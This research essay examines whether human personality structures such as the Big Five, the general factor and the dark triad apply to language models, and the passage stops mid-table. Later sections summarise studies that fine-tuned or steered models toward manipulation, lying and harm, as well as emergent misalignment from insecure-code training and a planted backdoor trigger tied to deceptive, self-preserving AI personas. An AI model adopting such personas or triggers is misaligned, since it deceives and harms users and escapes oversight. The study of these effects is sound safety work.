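Lukaszewski and colleagues (2017) had already found, in data from 55 nations, that the Big Five were less correlated with one another in nations with more niches. They estimated niche diversity from three indirect measures: the share of people living in cities, the variety of exports, and an index of income, education and life expectancy.

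Durkee, Lukaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *Niche Diversity Predicts Personality Structure Across 115 Nations*, repeated the test with 685,089 people who took a 50-item English questionnaire online. They also adjusted for differences between nations in how the items work. The covariance between traits was 0.52 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in niche diversity. This relation remained after controls for acquiescence, English proficiency, homicide and mortality, among others. The homicide and mortality controls bear on Janko Međedović's rival proposal that harsh environments explain the differences.

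In raw terms, the effect of niche diversity is small. Durkee and colleagues measured the effective number of dimensions, which is 5 if the five traits are unrelated and equally variable, and 1 if they all move together. It averaged 4.47 and rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation of niche diversity, so moving from two standard deviations below the average to two above would add only about half a dimension. That is much less than the difference between five dimensions and two, although people who answer English questionnaires online are probably the least likely to show so large a difference.

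In the simulation, people also vary more on each trait when there are more niches. Smaldino and colleagues found this pattern in the 55 nations, but Durkee and colleagues found no reliable relation in the 115. Smaldino and colleagues had used the pattern to argue against a closely related explanation, in which societies have similar numbers of niches but differ in how strictly people must conform to them. The later result weakens their case against that explanation, though they also argued that conformity alone would not change the number of factors.

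### Separating a real difference from a bad measurement

Random error alone can't explain the failures, because it weakens all correlations in the same proportion. In the surveys studied by Laajaj and colleagues, items for the same trait correlated about half as strongly as in the US sample (0.22 against 0.45). If random error were the only cause, items for different traits would also have correlated about half as strongly, at roughly 0.05. They correlated at 0.09, so something else made different traits look more alike.

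The correlations between traits in the Tsimane results could reflect a real link, as the niche hypothesis predicts, or a habit of giving flattering answers. Asking people about their spouses reduces the incentive to flatter oneself, but people may also flatter their spouses.

Schooling should bring people closer to the five factors if unfamiliarity with questionnaires explains their absence, but it should make little difference if niches explain it and people go on living the same kind of life. Tsimane people with some schooling came no closer to the five factors, which fits the niche explanation better. But most of those with schooling had probably had only a few years of it, so this is a weak test.

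Better evidence would come from records of behaviour, or from giving a population the same questionnaire repeatedly as new kinds of work appear. If niches shape traits, people who change roles should shift towards the traits that the new role rewards. For now, measurement problems probably explain much of the failure to find the five factors in large surveys. The Tsimane are a stronger case for a different structure, though that evidence comes from one society and one questionnaire.

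### Implications for language models

If the five factors can fail to appear among people, researchers can't assume that they exist in models. They need to show a match for each model and training method. A poor match may reflect response biases rather than a different structure. These biases are much stronger in off-the-shelf models than in the Tsimane, so they could hide five factors in a model more easily than in a person. Researchers can reduce this doubt as Gurven and colleagues did, by checking whether the result holds with different raters and subsets of items.

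Whether or not the niche simulation is right about people, it also suggests that researchers who correlate traits across models should count distinct training recipes as well as models. Developers train most assistants for similar roles. If 50 models came from only four recipes, and models with the same recipe had nearly the same traits, their scores could show at most three strong factors, which would only describe differences between the recipes.

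Developers who use human correlations to forecast side effects also have to choose a population. Literate samples are a sensible starting point because language models learn from text that literate people wrote. The choice could matter a lot for some traits. Extraversion and agreeableness correlate at 0.53 among the Tsimane, so Tsimane data would predict a much larger rise in agreeableness from extraversion training than typical student samples would.

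## A general factor: do all the good traits move together?

People who score high on the general factor of personality are, on average, more open-minded, hard-working, sociable, friendly and calm than people who score low. If language models had such a factor, and it also governed how they change, training a model to be more careful would make it somewhat kinder and calmer as well. Psychologists agree that ratings of the Big Five correlate, but disagree about whether the correlations come from the people being rated or from how raters fill in questionnaires.

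### From five factors to two, and from two to one

Digman (1997) analysed the correlations between the Big Five in 14 data sets and found two broader factors, which he called alpha and beta. Colin DeYoung and colleagues later renamed them stability and plasticity. Stability combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, while plasticity combines extraversion and openness. These two factors, which psychologists call metatraits, were also correlated, so in 2007 Janek Musek proposed a single factor above them, the "Big One". J. Philippe Rushton and Paul Irwing then reported a similar factor in other questionnaires and in Digman's data.

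*The General Factor of Personality* (van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker, 2010) combined 212 samples totaling 144,117 people. The next table shows its trait correlations, corrected for measurement error. The values are those Okada and colleagues reprint, except that neuroticism is reversed here.

| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Extraversion | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
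| Agreeableness | 1 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.43 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Emotional stability | 0.36 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Extraversion | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Openness | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 1 |

All ten correlations are positive, with an average of 0.31. Traits in the same metatrait correlate at 0.41 on average, and traits in different metatraits at 0.25. In a principal components analysis of this table, the first component accounts for 45% of the variance, with loadings from 0.56 for openness to 0.72 for conscientiousness.

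### How general is the factor?

The 45% figure is less impressive than it looks because, even if the five traits were completely unrelated, each of the five dimensions would account for 20%. Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021), in *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?*, put the usual share at 20 to 60%. For the first principal component of five scales, a share of 20% would be no evidence of a general factor.

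William Revelle and Joshua Wilt make this kind of objection in detail in *The general factor of personality: A general critique* (2013), arguing that the first factor an analyst extracts need not be a general one. In the four-trait example in the background section, the first unrotated factor also accounted for 45% of the variance, but most of that came from links within each pair of traits.

The correlations between traits from different groups are a better guide to the size of a general factor, because only something common to both groups can produce them. They average 0.25 in the table above, so a factor shared equally by all five traits would account for about a quarter of their variance. The first component accounts for 45% because it also includes variance specific to one metatrait.

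Scoring choices can also create a factor that looks general. If 24 traits are spaced evenly around a circle, each has an opposite on the other side, and their correlations average about zero. Reverse-scoring the 12 traits on one side makes about 70% of the correlations positive, so the traits now seem to share a common dimension, even though the people and the eigenvalues haven't changed. Scoring every trait towards its desirable end can have this effect.

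The scales may also correlate because some items reflect more than one trait. "Adventurous", for example, reflects both extraversion and openness, so placing it on either scale makes the two scales correlate. Ashton, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Higher-order factors of personality*, show that enough such items can produce correlated scales even when the underlying factors are unrelated. *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality* reanalysed Digman's 14 correlation tables with methods its authors considered more suitable. In almost all of them, the model with two metatraits fitted poorly or gave impossible estimates.

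### Good people or generous raters?

People who like someone tend to rate that person well on everything, which psychologists call halo. People can do the same when they rate themselves. Suppose kindness and tidiness are unrelated, but a rater's general liking accounts for 20% of the variance in each rating. The same rater's ratings of the two traits will then correlate at 0.2. If one rater rates kindness and another rates tidiness, and how much one likes each person is independent of how much the other does, the correlation drops to zero.

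In *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings*, Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues (2009) used several raters per person to separate halo from the metatraits, stability and plasticity. Raters agreed moderately about the metatraits, but halo was mostly unique to each rater. In self-ratings, halo correlated highly with a separate measure of self-flattery, based on how people rated their own intelligence, looks, athletic ability and knowledge of trivia. Halo was also stable over short intervals, so getting the same score twice does not show that the score measures a real trait.

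Ulrich Schimmack, who co-wrote the paper, later argued on his blog, Replication Index, that the general factor exists only in raters' minds. He fitted a model to self-ratings on a 100-item questionnaire in which the Big Five were independent and a separate evaluative factor affected every item. The five scales loaded between 0.36 and 0.41 on the evaluative factor, ignoring sign. Multiplying these loadings in pairs gives the average correlation between scales that the evaluative factor alone would produce, which is about 0.15, compared with an actual average of 0.17. People rating themselves too favorably could therefore explain nearly all the overlap in this sample. But in this model, anything that all the desirable items share counts as "bias", and self-ratings alone can't show whether that label is correct.

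A colleague and a spouse may rate the same person differently and both be right, because they see that person in different situations. A draft of the paper by Anusic and colleagues cited an estimate that 60 to 80% of the correlation between traits in a single rater's ratings comes from that rater's own biases. DeYoung, who reviewed the draft, thought this was probably too high because some of what only one rater sees is accurate.

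DeYoung's 2006 study, which used several raters, found that halo explained only part of the correlation between traits. DeYoung, Tai and colleagues (2026) controlled for more of the rival explanations at once in *Are the metatraits fact or artifact?*, which analysed American, Croatian and meta-analytic data. They corrected for acquiescence, used several raters to remove halo, and allowed items to load on more than one factor. The Big Five still correlated, and the correlations still formed two metatraits, stability and plasticity. But the metatraits did not consistently correlate with each other, although they should if a general factor lies above them. Stability and plasticity therefore have better support than the general factor does.

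### The case for social effectiveness

Defenders of the general factor argue that it measures a real ability to handle other people and one's own emotions. Someone with this ability could stay calm, get along with people and seem reliable, which would raise several trait scores at once. An anxious person might also learn to hide the anxiety. On this view, people give desirable answers partly because they tend to behave in desirable ways.

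Much of the evidence on the general factor concerns outcomes outside the questionnaire. In their 2010 paper, van der Linden and colleagues found that people with higher scores on the general factor received better ratings from their supervisors. Their 2021 review also links higher scores to leadership, social status and less delinquency. It cites a meta-analysis by Pelt and colleagues in which the correlation between extraversion and job performance fell from 0.15 to −0.01 once the general factor was removed.

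These findings show that the general score contains useful information, which is hard to explain if it measures only flattery. They are weaker evidence that the traits share a single cause. The general score combines all five traits, so it will predict job performance if conscientiousness does, whether or not the traits have a common cause.

The same problem affects the defenders' reply about agreement between raters. Van der Linden and colleagues reasonably object that some critics adjust for agreement on each of the Big Five before looking for agreement on the general factor, which removes part of what they are looking for. When researchers compare the general scores directly, different raters agree substantially. But direct comparison can show agreement even when there is no general factor. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.5 on each of five unrelated traits, their totals will also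 correlate at 0.5.

A test of emotional skill with right and wrong answers is more informative than a questionnaire, because people can't flatter themselves on it. Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence*, combined 142 data sources covering 36,268 people. The general factor correlated at about 0.85 with questionnaires on emotional intelligence, but only at about 0.28 with tests of it. The factor therefore probably reflects some real social skill, but much of the larger correlation may come from people describing themselves favourably on both the personality and emotional intelligence questionnaires.

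The dispute is older than the Big Five. According to *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency* (2021), psychologists in the mid-20th century disagreed about how to interpret the first factor in the MMPI, a clinical questionnaire. Jack Block saw it as resilience, while others attributed it to acquiescence or social desirability.

### Good and bad in the language itself

Researchers can also look for the factor in trait words, without a questionnaire. Cutler and Condon, in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, extracted the similarities between trait adjectives from language models and found a pattern very similar to the one in human ratings. Those ratings came from a study by Gerard Saucier and Lewis Goldberg in which people rated themselves and others on 435 words.

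*The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) applied the idea to the general factor, using three sets of words from classic studies. The largest dimension ran from socially undesirable to socially desirable words. It correlated at 0.86 with the general factor in Saucier and Goldberg's data, so words that load highly on one usually load highly on the other. Different prompts and statistical methods gave similar results.

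This is good evidence that language models learn which traits people consider good and group those traits together. It does not show whether good traits occur together in people or in a model's own behaviour. Writers are also subject to the halo effect. Someone who admires a politician may write that she is brave, honest and clever, and a model trained on such text will learn the association whether or not the description is accurate. Consistent with this, Peabody and Goldberg (1989) found that judgements about real people and judgements about how traits relate in meaning gave similar factors, though those based on meaning tended to be simpler.

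### Scores from 244 models

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) looked for the human personality factors in language models' descriptions of themselves. They first checked whether the items in five Big Five questionnaires made sense for a language model. The original items did not meet their standard, but versions adapted for models could. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

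Only 3% of the variance in scores came from differences between models. The scores also did not separate into the five factors. Four of the five merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, while the highest correlation in the human meta-analysis was 0.43. Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that alignment training moved the scores towards the socially desirable end.

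The differences behind this apparently very strong general factor are small, so even a modest response bias could account for most of them. Meyer and colleagues found that such bias accounts for most of the variation in questionnaire scores between models. A mixture of base and instruction-tuned models could also inflate the correlations. If half the models in a sample score two standard deviations higher than the rest on two otherwise unrelated traits, those traits correlate at 0.5 across the sample. A correlation of 0.92 would require a gap of almost seven standard deviations, so a mixture is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

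The shift after alignment training is closer to what a developer wants to know, because it is a difference between versions of the same model. But alignment training targets many qualities at once. To find out whether strengthening one good trait also strengthens others, researchers have to train one trait at a time.

### Three explanations for a good-bad dimension

Suppose a model's scores on all the desirable traits rise together. There are at least three possible explanations:

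- **A shared disposition.** Whatever makes the model more careful also makes it kinder and calmer in what it does.
- **Favourable self-description.** The model has learned to describe itself as a good assistant, whether or not it behaves like one.
- **Response bias.** The model leans towards one end of the scale or one labelled option, whatever the item says.

Okada and colleagues found that models can describe themselves flatteringly when told to make a good impression, but that doesn't show how much they flatter themselves without being asked.

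Human evidence alone can't tell us which of the three explanations is right for a given model, but they make different predictions about how its other traits would change if researchers trained it on conscientiousness alone.

| Measurement | Shared disposition | Favourable self-description | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw means of forward and reverse items | Move in opposite directions | Move in opposite directions | Move in the same direction |
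| Scores on balanced questionnaires | Improve | Improve | Stay about the same |
| Behaviour, as rated by judges | Improves | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |

Reverse-keyed items can identify response bias, but only behaviour can show whether a model's good traits reflect a shared disposition or just favourable self-description. Asking the model to choose between equally flattering statements would not distinguish the two, because if every good trait rises by the same amount, its choices should not change.

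Existing studies suggest that models' self-descriptions often don't match their behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gave 11 models a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and measured their behaviour. When the models played personas, their answers were about as consistent as people's, with average alphas between 0.79 and 0.86, but the correlation between their self-reports and the matching behaviour was only about 0.06 to 0.07. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality also did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and some were negatively correlated with it. A rise in all the desirable questionnaire scores is therefore poor evidence that a model behaves better.

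LLM judges can show a halo effect too, where the score for one trait influences the scores for others, so researchers should use a different judge for each trait. They also need to train the trait in both directions and include a control adapter.

The ten Big Five adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, described earlier, come close to this test. On average, the untargeted traits fell by about the same amount whether training raised a desirable trait or lowered one, so there is almost no sign of a shared good disposition in this model. The adapters also give little support for the metatraits. Conscientiousness and emotional stability did move together, as the stability factor predicts, but training that raised either extraversion or intellect, which form plasticity in people, lowered the other. The harmful side effects of warmth and cooperation training in other models are also evidence against a simple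 good-bad dimension.

The adapters' training may have hidden a weaker link between traits, because the teacher model tried to change one trait and hold the rest steady. A teacher that simply plays an excellent assistant would probably show several good traits at once, and a model trained on its examples could acquire them together. That might help explain the broad "good assistant" factor that researchers have found in models' own behaviour.

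## The dark triad and its common core

Models trained on one good trait show little sign of improving on the others. Bad traits might still spread, and a developer who accidentally makes a model manipulative would want to know whether it will also become callous. Psychologists have studied how such traits go together in people, mostly using three that Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams named the dark triad in 2002:

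- Machiavellianism: strategic manipulation for long-term gain, with a cynical view of other people.
- Narcissism: grandiosity, a sense of entitlement and a need for admiration.
- Psychopathy: callousness, impulsivity and a lack of remorse.

For example, a Machiavellian employee might flatter the manager for years to get a promotion. A narcissistic one might take credit for a colleague's work because he feels entitled to it, and a psychopathic one might empty the till on impulse. Narcissism and psychopathy are also clinical terms, but research on the dark triad mostly concerns milder levels of these traits in the general population.

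### How closely the three traits are related

Paulhus and Williams found that psychopathy correlated with narcissism at 0.50 and with Machiavellianism at 0.31, while narcissism and Machiavellianism correlated at 0.25. According to *The Dark Triad*, a page by Paulhus's laboratory at UBC, some researchers had argued that the three are the same trait outside clinical populations, but the laboratory found important differences between them.

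Later meta-analyses confirm that the traits overlap but disagree about whether they are distinct enough to study separately. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behaviors* concludes that they are, while *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), by Peter Muris and colleagues, questions this. The 2017 paper's correlations come from 42,359 people in total, according to the psychologist Stewart-Williams.

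Three positive correlations may suggest a common core, but they can't test for one. If a single factor produces all the overlap, each correlation equals the product of two loadings:

r(psychopathy, narcissism) = loading of psychopathy × loading of narcissism

and likewise for the other two pairs. That gives three equations for three unknown loadings, so there is usually an exact solution whether or not a core exists. For the correlations above, psychopathy's loading is √(0.50 × 0.31/0.25) = 0.79. Narcissism loads 0.64 and Machiavellianism 0.39. The supposed core would then account for 62% of the variance in psychopathy but only 16% in Machiavellianism. Testing the idea properly requires more than three traits.

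### The dark core and honesty-humility

In 2018, Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler published a test of whether dark traits share a common core. They measured nine traits: the triad plus egoism, sadism, spitefulness, moral disengagement, psychological entitlement and self-interest. They fitted a statistical model in which each item could reflect both its own trait and a general factor. All nine traits shared the general factor.

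"The Dark Core of Personality" calls the common core of dark traits D, and defines it as a tendency to maximise one's own utility while disregarding, accepting or maliciously provoking harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so. Two people with the same level of D may behave differently, or may justify the same behaviour with different beliefs. For example, one may cheat because he feels entitled to more, and another because he thinks everyone else cheats.

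Critics argue that D is mostly a new name for low honesty-humility, the sixth factor in HEXACO. Kibeom Lee and Michael Ashton reported in 2005 that all three triad traits correlate strongly with low honesty-humility, and that HEXACO explains the correlations among them better than the Big Five does. In 2018, Gordon Hodson and colleagues estimated that the factor common to the triad correlates almost perfectly with low honesty-humility.

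Moshagen's group replied that D is broader than low honesty-humility. People low in honesty-humility exploit others for gain, but a spiteful person will accept a loss to hurt someone. D also includes beliefs that justify mistreating others, such as the idea that gullible people deserve to be cheated. This reply is more convincing for spite and sadism than for the original triad, where low honesty-humility seems to cover nearly everything the traits share.

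The two accounts suggest different side effects in a model. If the core is low honesty-humility, a model could become greedy and deceitful while staying patient and pleasant, because HEXACO puts patience in a separate factor. If the core is D, developers should also expect cruelty that benefits nobody.

### Training models on dark questionnaires

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model on one dark trait brings out the other two. The researchers fine-tuned eight versions of each of seven models, 56 in total. The models are all now old: Llama 3.3 70B, versions 2.0 and 2.5 of Gemini Flash, and both the full-size and mini versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

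The training examples came from questionnaires written for people. Each example asked how the model would respond to a statement, and the answer was always "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever indicated more of the trait. There were 36 items for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, although the GPT models received only 44 of the psychopathy items because the rest broke OpenAI's usage rules. A fourth version trained on all three sets, about 140 items. The other four versions, the "light" models, trained on the opposite answers.

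The researchers then gave each version the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire that shares no items with the training sets. The next table shows the average score (on a scale from 1 to 5) before training and the change after each kind of training. Bold marks the trained trait.

| | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
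| Trained on Machiavellianism | **+1.49** | +0.95 | +1.70 |
| Trained on narcissism | +1.08 | **+1.04** | +1.20 |
| Trained on psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | **+1.42** |
| Trained on all three | +1.26 | +1.11 | +1.41 |

Narcissism training raised narcissism slightly less than it raised the other two traits. Machiavellianism training raised psychopathy most. One likely reason is that psychopathy started lowest and had the most room to rise.

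Averaging over the three single-trait rows removes this advantage, because each trait is targeted once and untargeted twice. Targeted traits rose by 1.32 points on average and untargeted ones by 1.16, or 88% as much. If changes in models followed the correlations that Paulhus and Williams found in people, untargeted traits would move 25 to 50% as much. The comparison is rough because those percentages refer to standard deviations, not points on a scale. Even so, the three traits behaved much more like a single trait in these models than they do in people.

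The training sets themselves explain part of this. The narcissism set taught the model to agree with "I find it easy to manipulate people", which is close to the definition of Machiavellianism. The Machiavellianism and psychopathy sets both include an item about telling people what they want to hear. To balance the answers, the researchers also reworded some items, and in the narcissism set the model learned to disagree strongly with "I like to do things for other people". Training on one trait was therefore partly training on the others. (The same overlap between questionnaires probably inflates the correlations in people too.)

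The dark and light training sets each contained as many agreements as disagreements, yet they moved the scores in opposite directions, so a habit of agreeing can't explain the results. The light versions averaged 1.89 across the three traits, compared with about 2.5 before training. But instead of learning three traits, the models may simply have learned to choose the answer a bad person would give.

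### Empathy, moral dilemmas and lies

Lulla and colleagues also gave the models an empathy questionnaire and a set of moral dilemmas. The questionnaire covered understanding other people's emotions and taking pleasure in their suffering. The dilemmas came in pairs, with harm that serves a greater good in one version and harm that neither moral rules nor good outcomes would justify in the other. One pair concerns testing a dangerous drug to cure either a lethal disease or the flu.

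In the deception task, the model knows what each of two options would pay and sends a message to another player who doesn't. In three of the six trials, lying benefits the model at the other player's expense. In the other three, telling the truth benefits the other player at little or no cost to the model.

| Test | Before training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
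| Lack of pleasure in others' suffering (1–5) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 |
| Understanding others' emotions (1–5) | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |
| Endorses harm without justification | 22% | 54% | 40% | 50% |
| Endorses harm for a greater good | 50% | 71% | 68% | 71% |
| Lies for its own benefit | 34% | 48% | 54% | 51% |
| Tells the truth when it helps the other player | 80% | 74% | 60% | 67% |

All three kinds of training made the models' answers worse on the moral and deception tests. The models lied in about half of the deception trials, which is evidence that they weren't simply choosing the worst answer every time, since a model doing that would lie in every trial.

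### How closely the models mirror people

Lulla and colleagues conclude that the trained models closely mirror antisocial people. They base this on a study of 318 adults who took the Short Dark Triad and similar tests. In both the models and people, dark traits go with less concern for others' feelings and more willingness to cause harm, but the details match less well.

The results for people and language models match best on narcissism. Narcissistic people rated themselves as better at understanding emotions and told more selfish lies, and narcissism training had the largest effect on both in language models. However, the statistical model behind the human result had a cross-validated R² of −0.09, which means it predicted narcissism in new people slightly worse than guessing the average would have. The human pattern is therefore uncertain. A language model that has learned to call itself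 extraordinary may also rate its emotional understanding highly simply as part of that self-praise.

The results in people and models match less well for Machiavellianism. In people, it was linked to endorsing harm for a greater good but had almost no link to endorsing unjustified harm, which Lulla and colleagues interpret as moral flexibility. In models, Machiavellianism training increased endorsement of harm for a greater good by 22 percentage points and of unjustified harm by 32. Pleasure in others' suffering was most strongly linked to psychopathy in people, but in models it rose most after Machiavellianism training.

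Machiavellianism and psychopathy were the most closely related pair in the adults, and consistent with this, Machiavellianism training raised psychopathy more than narcissism. But narcissism rose least whatever the training, so scores on its scale may simply be harder to raise. The human ranking also varies between studies. In the 2002 study by Paulhus and Williams, which used different questionnaires, psychopathy was closest to narcissism.

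Another problem is that training and most of the tests shared a format. They required a short choice or rating, and a system prompt told the models to simulate personality profiles. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the models overfitted to short answers in training and so became worse at following instructions. We therefore can't tell whether the trained models would manipulate a user in an ordinary conversation.

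### Exploitation without deception

If one undivided core drives all dark behaviour, strengthening that core should increase every kind. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, examined this by steering Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each meant to represent a single idea. They had the model answer 140 dark-trait items twice, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one, and selected the three features that differed most between the two sets of answers. These were labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

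Strengthening all three features raised the average score on 12 new scenarios from 1.38 to 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. (Berg and Lulla report an enormous standardised effect of 10.6, but this mostly reflects how little the score varied between repeated runs.) The increase was uneven:

| Scenario | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage | 2.0 | 4.0 |
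| Claiming credit for the team's work | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Letting a useful misunderstanding continue | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Retaliating after a public insult | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Letting a colleague take the blame | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hiding a defect from someone buying a car | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Berg and Lulla classify the last two as deception and conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on separate mechanisms. They also found no change in the deception task from the earlier study, but this is weak evidence because a prompt telling the model to be "deeply Machiavellian" didn't change its answers on that task either.

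The two scenarios are better evidence. The same prompt raised the average across all 12 items to 4.83, for a total about 2 points below the maximum of 60. Both deception items must therefore have scored at least 3, so the model could answer them differently. But the categories are hard to separate. Letting someone continue to misunderstand is also a kind of deception, and on the moral dilemmas the steered model became willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner.

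Narcissism provides further evidence against a single core. Strengthening the features raised all three triad scores, with psychopathy rising most (from 1.65 to 3.00). Weakening them lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy but raised narcissism by about 0.4 points, roughly as much as strengthening them had. The features therefore seem to have no consistent effect on narcissism, and steering in either direction may just disturb those answers. The same problem affects the moral dilemmas, where both strengthening and weakening the features led the model to endorse more harm.

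Steering the "acting without consequences" feature alone increased aggression and callousness, while steering "manipulation and control" alone increased exploitation without affecting either. Steering the features together raised the overall score by 0.77, less than the 0.85 total of the individual increases. The overall score therefore doesn't support Berg and Lulla's claim that the combined effect exceeded the sum of the individual ones.

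These findings suggest that dark behaviours are partly separable in one model, tested on a short, unvalidated set of scenarios. They don't contradict the dark core as a description of people, because a statistical factor can summarise several mechanisms that tend to occur together.

### Emergent misalignment

The researchers in the studies above chose training items or features for their connection to dark traits, but harmful behaviour can also spread from training that has no obvious connection to personality. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including claims that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this kind of broad harmful behaviour after narrow training "emergent misalignment". They published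 an updated version of the study in *Nature* in 2026.

Other narrow training sets have the same effect. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super 120B on about 18,000 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sports advice. When the only countermeasure was an unfamiliar label in the system prompt, the model gave risky advice in 49% of new cases. Its average rate of misaligned answers on six broader tests was 41%.

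The researchers also tried to confine the harm to a single context. Before training the base model on the risky advice, they trained it on invented documents about AI systems that behave badly only when a made-up trigger word is present. They then included this word in the system prompts of the risky advice examples. The rates fell to 21% and 17% when the word was absent, but both rose sharply when it was present.

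O'Brien and colleagues gave this model the multiple-choice test TRAIT with and without the trigger word. With the word in the system prompt:

- Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy all rose from low scores to near the top of the scale.
- Agreeableness and conscientiousness fell.
- Extraversion and neuroticism rose.
- Openness changed little.

Of the desirable traits, the trigger lowered only agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, the three that make up the stability metatrait in people. If it had merely reversed a general factor of good traits, extraversion and openness would have fallen too.

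The profile also resembles the human dark triad in some respects. Psychopathic people tend to be less conscientious, and narcissistic people tend to be more extraverted. The direction of each change, except the one in openness, was the same across five versions of the model trained on different writing styles.

This is still weak evidence that risky advice activates a human-like dark personality. The invented documents had already described AI systems that deceive and pursue their own survival when the trigger word is present. The model may have answered TRAIT the way those systems would, even if it learned nothing about personality from the risky advice.

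### Does the dark core explain emergent misalignment?

A dark core would explain why training on insecure code or bad advice leads to other harmful behaviour, since the training would strengthen the core and the core would produce the other behaviour. But if the only evidence for the core is that harmful behaviours appear together, "dark core" is just a name for that pattern and doesn't explain it.

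The definition of D doesn't fit well either. It describes people who pursue their own gain at others' expense or set out to hurt others. A model gains nothing obvious from giving dangerous medical advice. D would apply if the model wanted to hurt the user, but researchers would need evidence of that beyond the harmful advice itself.

Context is an even bigger difficulty. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class. The answers contained the same kind of flawed code, but the model did not become broadly misaligned. O'Brien and colleagues found that harm spread less when the system prompt during training told the model to give dangerous advice. If writing harmful answers were enough to strengthen a dark disposition, this context should have made little difference.

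More plausibly, the model learns what kind of character would write the training answers. A programmer who secretly inserts security flaws is probably malicious, while one who does so for a class is probably a helpful teacher. Once the model adopts the malicious character, it may also acquire the other traits people expect in a villain. Researchers have found internal features for such personas, and these features may be a common cause of the different harmful behaviours.

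On this account, the spread depends on people's impressions of which bad traits go together, and it may be more like a role than a trait. People's dark traits are fairly stable across situations, but O'Brien and colleagues found that telling the model it was in "quarantine mode" raised its misalignment on the broader tests from 17% to 37%, even without the trigger word.

The dark core (D) could still be useful if it predicted which harmful behaviours will spread most. Researchers could rank behaviours by how strongly each loads on D in people, fine-tune models on several narrow tasks, and check whether the behaviours with higher loadings increase more. They would also need to compare this ranking with a simpler one based only on how bad each behaviour sounds. If the two rankings predicted the changes equally well, D would add nothing to the observation that models can learn to play a villain.

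## Agency and communion: placing sycophancy and assertiveness on the interpersonal circle

A model that drops a correct answer because the user objects is neither greedy nor cruel, so the dark traits don't describe it well. It looks more like a friendly person who gives way too easily. Psychologists map such styles on the interpersonal circumplex, a circle with two axes. The horizontal axis, communion, runs from cold to warm, and the vertical axis, agency, runs from submissive to dominant. (Communion resembles the warmth axis in people's impressions of traits, but agency concerns control rather than competence.)

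*An atlas of personality, emotion and behaviour* traces the interpersonal circle to the psychoanalyst Harry Stack Sullivan, who in 1948 sketched an interaction between two people as a set of arcs. After his death, a group at the Kaiser Foundation that included Timothy Leary made his ideas measurable, and Leary's book *The Interpersonal Diagnosis of Personality* made the circle famous. Jerry Wiggins later developed adjective scales for it. The revised scales have 64 adjectives in eight groups, called octants, according to *Dynamic Facial Health Predicts Psychological First Impressions*.

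### Eight octants

The octants lie 45 degrees apart. The example words below come from *Seamless Interaction* (2025), a data set of recorded conversations.

| Angle | Octant | Example words | Ideal correlation with warm-submissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Warm | sympathetic, cooperative | 0.71 |
| 45° | Warm-dominant | outgoing, friendly | 0 |
| 90° | Dominant | confident, determined | −0.71 |
| 135° | Cold-dominant | arrogant, aggressive | −1 |
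| 180° | Cold | insensitive, impolite | −0.71 |
| 225° | Cold-submissive | distant, inhibited | 0 |
| 270° | Submissive | timid, lazy | 0.71 |
| 315° | Warm-submissive | modest, accommodating | 1 |

The last column is the cosine of the angle between two octants. Neighbouring octants should correlate positively, octants at right angles should be uncorrelated, and opposite octants should correlate negatively. Measurement error weakens real correlations, and the circle is never perfect. *Bayesian and Maximum-Likelihood Modeling and Higher-Level Scores of Interpersonal Problems* reports that dominance and love (another name for warmth) correlated at −0.31 instead of zero in one questionnaire on interpersonal problems.

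### From octant scores to two axes

To place someone on the circle, we weight each octant score zᵢ by the cosine or sine of its angle θᵢ:

communion = ¼ Σ zᵢ cos θᵢ

agency = ¼ Σ zᵢ sin θᵢ

The factor of ¼ is there because the eight squared cosines add up to 4, as do the eight squared sines. Here is an invented profile for an assistant, with scores in standard deviations from the average.

| Octant | Score | Score × cos θ | Score × sin θ |
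|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Warm-dominant | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
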